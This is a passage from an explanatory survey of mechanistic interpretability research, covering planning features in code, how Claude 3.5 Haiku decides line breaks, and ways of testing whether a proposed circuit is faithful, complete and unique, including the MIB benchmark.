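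Gemma-3-27B thus resembles Haiku in where it stores the rhyme, but the evidence for planning is weaker. Ma and Rui measured whether the ending switched to another rhyme, which could happen even if the model carries only a sound forward and chooses the word at the end. They did not test whether the words in between led up to the new ending. The patching results also come from only five pairs of first lines, and the effect varied widely between them. Nobody has yet explained why this model differs from the others, some of which are larger.

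### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues tried to turn the idea of planning into a procedure that works for any task. They used features from sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct a layer's output from that same output. A feature at an earlier position counts as planning for a future token if it meets two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding:** when one applies the unembedding matrix to the feature's output direction, the future token is among the top-ranked tokens.
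- **Precursor influence:** when one subtracts the feature's direction and lets the model write on, the next token changes, at least one token between it and the future token changes, and the future token no longer appears.

For the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nainani and colleagues ran their procedure on the tokens leading up to "habit" and found no feature that met both criteria. Features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last step. Others responded to the sounds of the first line or to compulsion, as in "had to grab", and these seemed to combine late to select the word, which the researchers call improvisation.

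The researchers did find planning in code. They took 60 short programming problems that the model could solve and traced several of its solutions. In one, the task was to sort a list of students' marks by the second item in each pair, which has index 1 in Python. After `sorted(marks`, the model wrote a comma to add a sorting rule ending in `x[1]`. A feature at the word "sorted" already promoted the token "1". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

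In another problem, the model had to find the largest number that a set of digits can form. It began by writing `digits` because it was about to sort the digits. Suppressing a feature for "sort" made it begin with `max` instead, and "sort" never appeared. Nainani and colleagues also report that Gemma switched between planning and improvisation on similar problems, and even from one token to the next.

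The first criterion relies on a logit-lens reading of a feature, so it can miss a plan that doesn't correspond to a single token. Qwen's rhyme features represent sounds, and a similar feature for "-abit" in Gemma might not have "habit" among its top tokens. The negative result on the couplet is therefore evidence against a lens-readable plan for the whole word, but not against every kind of preparation.

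The lens can also produce false positives, particularly in early layers. The feature for "1" is in the model's first layer, as is a feature in a third example that promotes the "2" in a formula and is active at the word "find" in the problem's description. A first-layer feature at "sorted" might represent sorting in general and point towards "1" only by chance. Suppressing it could still change the program and remove the "1". The "sort" example is more convincing because it comes from layer 17.

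The second criterion for backward planning is weaker than the test Hanna and Ameisen used on couplets, because it requires only that the tokens in between change, not that they prepare for the future token. Steering Qwen's rhymes also changed the words in between, but the new words didn't fit the new rhyme any better. In the sorting example, though, the link is easy to see because the program needs the comma before the "1".

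Nainani and colleagues labelled some cases "can't say" and excluded them from their counts. In these cases, the future token also appeared in the prompt, so its feature may have reflected the prompt rather than what the model was going to write. In one case, the model was about to write "for", which was already in the prompt, and suppressing the feature broke the code altogether.

### How a model decides to start a new line

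A newline is a token, and its probability can depend on the word that comes after it. Many documents in training data, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of a fixed maximum width. When a model continues one of these documents, it must end the line if the next word doesn't fit. It must therefore predict something about that word before it writes either the word or the newline.

One of the groups that Michaud and colleagues found in the smallest Pythia model consisted of newlines. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later worked out much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts newlines, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They wrapped prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku usually gave the newline a high probability in the right places.

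The main example uses a line width of 50 characters. The current line is 42 characters long and ends in "called", and the next word should be "aluminum". Only 8 characters remain, but the word takes up 10 with its space and full stop. Haiku gives the newline a probability of 0.79.

The model receives text as tokens, so it has to compute the length of the line in characters. Several attention heads in the first two layers estimate it from the number of tokens since the last newline and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. No single head's estimate is accurate, but their combined output is.

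Haiku represents the resulting count as a position along a curve in about six dimensions of the residual stream. The width of earlier lines has a similar curve, stored at the newline tokens. Certain heads then compare the two. For a current count $i$ and a line width $k$, such a head computes an attention score

$$s(i,k) = (W_Q\,c_i)\cdot(W_K\,w_k)$$

where $c_i$ and $w_k$ are the vectors for the count and the width, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. These matrices rotate the curves so that the score is highest when $k$ is slightly larger than $i$. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier newline when the current line is almost full. Different heads respond at different distances from the edge, and together they give a fairly precise estimate of the characters remaining.

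In its late layers, the model combines this estimate with its prediction of the next word. The most influential feature in the aluminum example activates when the next word would exceed the line width. It raises the probability of the newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a feature that detects the edge of the line and one that promotes "aluminum".

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account in several ways. Removing the dimensions that hold the character count had a large effect on loss only where the next token was a newline. They also changed the count without changing the text:

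$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Here $a$ is the model's internal vector, $\mu_{42}$ is the average vector for tokens at character 42, and $\mu_c$ is the average for another count $c$. Changing only the six dimensions altered whether Haiku broke the line. The same kind of change to the model's representation of the number of characters remaining also changed the newline's probability.

One test worked like an optical illusion. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous newline, but in files that record changes to code they also attend to the marker "@@". When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum text without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the newline prediction broke down. Of 180 two-character strings tested, most lowered the newline's probability only moderately, and the few that lowered it sharply mostly came from code. The more the heads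 attended to a string, the more the probability tended to change. A general sensitivity to unusual characters would not explain this pattern.

This also fits the definition of backward planning over a very short distance, because the word "aluminum" influences the newline before it. The evidence that the word affects the decision is weaker than the evidence for the counting. Gurnee and colleagues directly changed the count and the space remaining, but their evidence for the next word's influence comes mainly from the feature graph and from average activity for words of different lengths. The predictions didn't fit another explanation they considered, that Haiku might move probability to the newline from every word that is too long.

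Some steps remain unexplained, including how Haiku derives one line width from several earlier lines and how it handles words of more than one token. The result may not hold for every model. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which applies the same line-wrapping task to open models, reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts newlines.

The newline's probability gave Gurnee and colleagues a clear behaviour to explain but did not show which quantities produced it. They first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching and made little progress. They had not separated the current character count from the line width, and they did not expect to find the width only at newline tokens. They had also started by probing for numbers represented along a straight line. Such a probe predicts the character count with $R^2 = 0.985$, where 1 is perfect, even though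 Haiku represents the count on a curve. They could design interventions to test the mechanism only after the feature graph had shown which quantities Haiku tracks.

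## Testing whether a proposed circuit is correct and unique

Tracing a prediction back through a model produces a proposed circuit, such as the heads and features that Haiku uses to end a line. The circuit may give the right probabilities and still be wrong, because different components could give the same probabilities. Researchers therefore need ways to test a finished circuit and to check that those tests work.

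### Two ways to build an induction head

A transformer can build an induction head in at least two ways. Suppose a text has "D" at position 12, "urs" at position 13, and another "D" at position 40. In the mechanism described so far, a previous-token head marks position 13 as following "D", and the induction head at position 40 attends to the position with that mark.

In the other mechanism, an earlier head at position 40 finds the first "D" and copies its position, 12. The induction head shifts this stored position by one and attends to position 13. This works only if the residual stream contains each token's absolute position, as it does in GPT-2. Some of GPT-2's induction heads seem to work this way.

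Either way, the induction head attends to "urs" and raises its logit. If both mechanisms raise it by the same amount, the probabilities and losses are identical, and so is every display drawn from them. A picture of the induction head's attention would look the same too. Interventions can tell them apart:

| Intervention | Head that matches on the previous token | Head that shifts a stored position |
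| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the mark for "D" at position 13 with a mark for "B" | Stops predicting "urs" | Still predicts "urs" |
| Change the position stored at 40 from 12 to 20 | Still predicts "urs" | Predicts the token at position 21 |

A model can also contain both kinds of head, in which case each intervention might have only part of its expected effect.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

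Wang and colleagues judged their circuit for John and Mary by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and later researchers have calculated these in several ways. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the following formulas for the first two:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

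Here $m$ is the average logit difference between the right and wrong answers. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, $\overline{C}$ is the model with the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated.

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model and 0.5 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.3, its faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5), or 0.8. If the rest of the model alone gives 1.2, completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5), or 0.2. Despite the name, the ideal completeness score is 0, which means that nothing outside the circuit contributes to the preference for the right answer.

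A circuit can do well on faithfulness and badly on completeness. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, a circuit with only one of them may have a faithfulness of 1. The other head can still produce the answer when the circuit is removed, so the completeness score is then also close to 1, which is a bad result on that measure.

The full model has perfect scores on both measures, so researchers also need a measure that penalises unnecessary parts. To test minimality, they remove one connection $e$ from the circuit at a time and measure how much the circuit's score $s$ changes on average:

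$$\delta(e,C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,s(C(x),y) - s(C_{-e}(x),y)\,\big|$$

$C_{-e}$ is the circuit without connection $e$, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is its correct answer. A connection looks unnecessary if its $\delta$ is near zero, but two connections that back each other up may both have a $\delta$ near zero, and removing both could still break the circuit.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

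All three measures depend on how the researcher defines "ablated". *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices the researcher has to make, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections and what to replace them with. It compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made the same choices.

They then retested the circuit for John and Mary. In the original study, its 26 heads recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Small changes to the test moved this figure a lot:

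| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- |
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Replace values with those from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Make no distinction between token positions | Lower |
| Calculate the average from more reference prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Much higher |

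The circuit's original description specifies both connections and token positions. When Miller and colleagues tested that version, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit's output typically favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did.

Averaging the logit differences before dividing can give a different result from dividing first, because some prompts have a small logit difference. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The circuit averages 2 and the model 2.25, so the circuit recovers 89%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%.

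Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model gives the two names nearly equal probability. An average near 100% can therefore combine scores far above and far below 100%, so anyone who reports an average should also show the spread.

To find out whether one of these tests is the right one, Miller and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Researchers know exactly how these networks work because the weights come from a known program rather than from training. One of the networks reads a string and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

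An attention head in this network receives its input directly from the token vectors but uses only their position information. Replacing that input with zeros removes this information, so a circuit tested this way must include the connection from the token vectors to the head. Positions are the same in every string, so replacing the input with that from another string preserves the information, and the circuit can leave out the connection.

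Earlier researchers tested three automatic search methods on this network and another compiled one, and none fully recovered the supposedly correct circuit. The researchers had defined that circuit by replacing values with zeros, while the methods searched by swapping in values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement for both and had every method search for connections, all three found the correct circuit.

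Even a network that people wrote by hand has no single correct circuit until researchers decide what counts as part of the task. In the John and Mary task, they have to decide whether to include predicting that a name comes next. Zero ablation tests this ability, but mean ablation doesn't.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

A faithfulness of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing how faithful a circuit has to be. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the three standards into statistical tests that a circuit passes or fails.

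- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing a useless one. To estimate the effect of a useless connection, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove a connection from each.

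The tests covered two compiled Tracr networks and four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. One of the four completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and another completes the documentation of a Python function.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both compiled networks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
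| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| John and Mary | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The tests are strict. For example, the equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much, so a circuit that scores slightly lower on every prompt fails. Shi and colleagues also ran more lenient tests that compared the published circuits with random ones, and say the published circuits are far from random. They could improve some of the circuits, since removing 20% of the connections in two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

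Passing one of these tests is less informative than failing it, because each test starts from the assumption that the circuit is ideal and rejects it only if the data contradict that assumption. With too few prompts, a poor circuit could pass. The circuits that failed include the most studied one in the field.

### How many circuits fit one small network

Even if a circuit passes every test, other circuits might pass too. Large models have too many possible circuits to try them all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used a network small enough to try every circuit, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

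Running every possible part of a network by itself revealed 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations that treated its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and fitted their activity, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

Many of these explanations describe different algorithms. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the other way round", and each version has its own intermediate steps.

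Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms and looking for neurons that could carry out their steps. To test a match, they swapped in the neurons' values from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Activation patching, which can distinguish the two kinds of induction head, could not show which algorithm this network uses.

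The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, perhaps because fewer neurons were free for each gate, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem. Two circuits count as different if one has a single extra connection, and the search only checked whether each circuit gives the right output on its own. A completeness test would reject some of them, because if two separate circuits can each compute XOR, the network still works when either one is removed. But the test would not help to choose between hundreds of interpretations of the same neurons. Méloux and colleagues add that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

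Nobody knows whether language models have as many alternative circuits. Méloux and colleagues trained a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that large transformers may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should show why.

### When two descriptions can both be right

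One reply is that several explanations of the same behaviour can be valid if they describe it at different levels, as with descriptions of a computer program and of the chip that runs it. Méloux and colleagues agree, but they deliberately compared explanations at the same level. The two accounts of the induction head conflict in the same way, since they predict different results when someone changes the mark at "urs".

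A more practical reply is that an explanation only needs to predict and control what the model does. This is reasonable if the goal is, for example, to stop the model from copying a name, and removing an attention head does that. But an explanation that gets the mechanism wrong can predict the result of every intervention tried so far and fail on the next one. Identifying the right mechanism therefore matters if a researcher wants to know what the model will do on unfamiliar text.

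Circuits made of neurons and circuits made of learned features are a better example of compatible descriptions. Researchers have often preferred features because they expected a neuron circuit to need far too many neurons. Arora and colleagues tested this expectation on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do".

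Earlier comparisons used the output of each MLP layer, where every number mixes contributions from many neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They also improved the neuron-ranking method, which estimates each neuron's effect from gradients in a simplified copy of the model. With both changes, a circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, as good as a same-sized circuit of sparse-autoencoder features.

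Arora and colleagues then asked a version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic had studied the same question in a different model, using transcoder features, and found groups of features that stood for steps such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The Llama circuit had 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out the 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups. For five of the six, changing the group's activity altered the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state.

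The similarity is encouraging, but the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, which made a familiar pattern easier to find. A sparse circuit can also be hard to read. In the agreement task, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to reach 80% faithfulness.

An algorithm can also stay the same while the parts that carry it out change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked how Pythia models did the John and Mary task as they trained on 300 billion tokens. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one after about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance hardly changed.

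To check whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each of its steps contributed at different points in training. In one step, the S-inhibition heads affect where the name movers attend. To score this step, the team divided the effect of ablating those heads by the effect of ablating every component that could influence the name movers. The scores for all the steps generally stayed above 50%, and the heads that directly favour the right name accounted for more than 70% of the model's performance. The result was similar in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

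It therefore remained fair to say that "name movers copy the name that S-inhibition heads have left available", but not that "head 4.6 copies the name". Tigges and colleagues followed the algorithm for only one task in one model family, and they expect that harder tasks could allow a wider range of solutions.

### One task, several mechanisms

Most tests average over a set of prompts that a researcher has grouped together, but the model may not treat them as one task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that a faithfulness score can hide this. They combined addition problems with questions about what a box contains, given a list of which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections.

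| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and box circuits clearly differ, since each does badly on the other's task. The mixed circuit does well on both because it contains parts of each. It shares 28% of its connections with both of the other circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit, and 55% with only the box circuit. Readers can't tell from its high faithfulness that it combines two mechanisms.

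A circuit found for one variant of a task can also work on another variant. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the kind of words. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related ones. In 43 of 136 comparisons, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did.

On the box prompts, for example, a circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B using questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The exception was repeated sequences, the standard test for induction, where all nine comparisons worked in both directions.

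The 86 one-way results could mean that one variant uses a larger version of the other's mechanism, or that the two mechanisms only partly overlap. The seven pairs that failed both ways still shared many connections. Their median overlap, as a share of all connections in either circuit, was 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that worked both ways. The two mechanisms in such a pair are therefore better described as variations than as separate circuits.

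Before looking for circuits, Rai and colleagues suggest estimating how much each connection contributes to the answer on each prompt, then grouping prompts with similar patterns. Michaud and colleagues similarly grouped tokens by their gradients, but Rai and colleagues also find a testable circuit for each group.

When the method grouped prompts from mixtures of tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. Within a task, there were seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other, and the method separated all or most of the prompts in these pairs by variant. In four of the seven, the groups' circuits also clearly worked on different variants, while random grouping produced any such difference in only two. For pairs where at least one circuit had worked on the other variant, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers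 also had to specify how many groups to make within a task, which someone with unfamiliar prompts wouldn't know.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging across prompts. When a head attends to a token, the method removes the contributions of earlier components from the head's input, starting with the most important, until the attention falls below a threshold. It treats the removed contributions as the cause of the attention. The method needs only one run of the model and no second prompt.

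In a test on the John and Mary task with two name orders and 15 wordings, the circuits found in GPT-2 Small fell into two clear groups according to whether the right name came first or second in the opening phrase. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead. A single average circuit for either model would have mixed these groups.

GPT-2 Small uses name mover head 9.9 whether the correct name comes first or second, but the head receives different information in each case. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as something like the second item of a pair, and head 9.9 responds to that mark. When the correct name comes first, head 9.9 depends on more general cues about repeated structure. This may help explain why Miller and colleagues found the original circuit more faithful when the correct name came second.

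A language model wrote these descriptions of the marks, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. They tested whether a description fitted the texts that activated a signal better than it fitted random texts. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of the signals passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to produce its output, so part of each circuit is missing.

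In a multilingual model, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. The model used many of the same heads in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but those heads passed partly different signals to each other in each language. Two circuits with the same heads can therefore work differently.

### A shared benchmark

Every study chose its own prompts, ablations and scores, so researchers had no good way to tell whether a new method for finding circuits was better than an old one. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixed these choices for four ordinary models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four tasks: John and Mary, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. A hidden test set for John and Mary contains new names and objects, so that methods can't succeed by fitting the public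 examples.

The benchmark tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, instead of judging one circuit. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a share $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR measures how well a circuit performs the task, so higher is better, while CMD measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so 0 is best. Leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, may raise faithfulness from 1 to 1.3, which improves CPR but makes CMD worse. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend CPR for finding the parts that support a behaviour and CMD for explaining everything the model does to produce it.

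A second part of the benchmark tests methods for locating a single variable inside the model, such as the position of the correct answer. A good method finds internal values that change the model's answer as expected when replaced.

| Type of method | How it works | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution, for circuits | Estimates the effect of each component or connection, often from gradients | Among the best |
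| Mask optimisation, for circuits | Learns which connections to keep | Among the best |
| Distributed alignment search, for variables | Learns from interventions which directions carry a chosen variable | Best |
| Sparse autoencoders, for variables | Use features learned without reference to the variable | No better than the model's own neurons |

The result for sparse autoencoders fits well with the small neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found. They also report that their gradient method is the best attribution method on this benchmark.

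*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports further progress from a competition held later in 2025. Combining several circuit-finding methods worked particularly well, as did dropping components whose contribution was unstable. For locating variables, methods that could learn non-linear patterns did much better than earlier results.

If the benchmark used only faithfulness scores, it would have the problems that Méloux and Rai found, since a method could score well with one of many possible circuits or with a mixture of them. Mueller and colleagues therefore also trained a small model to do the John and Mary task with a circuit they had chosen in advance. This lets them measure how often a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. But the test covers only one circuit for one task, and a method that recovers that circuit may still merge the different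 mechanisms that an ordinary model uses for different prompts.
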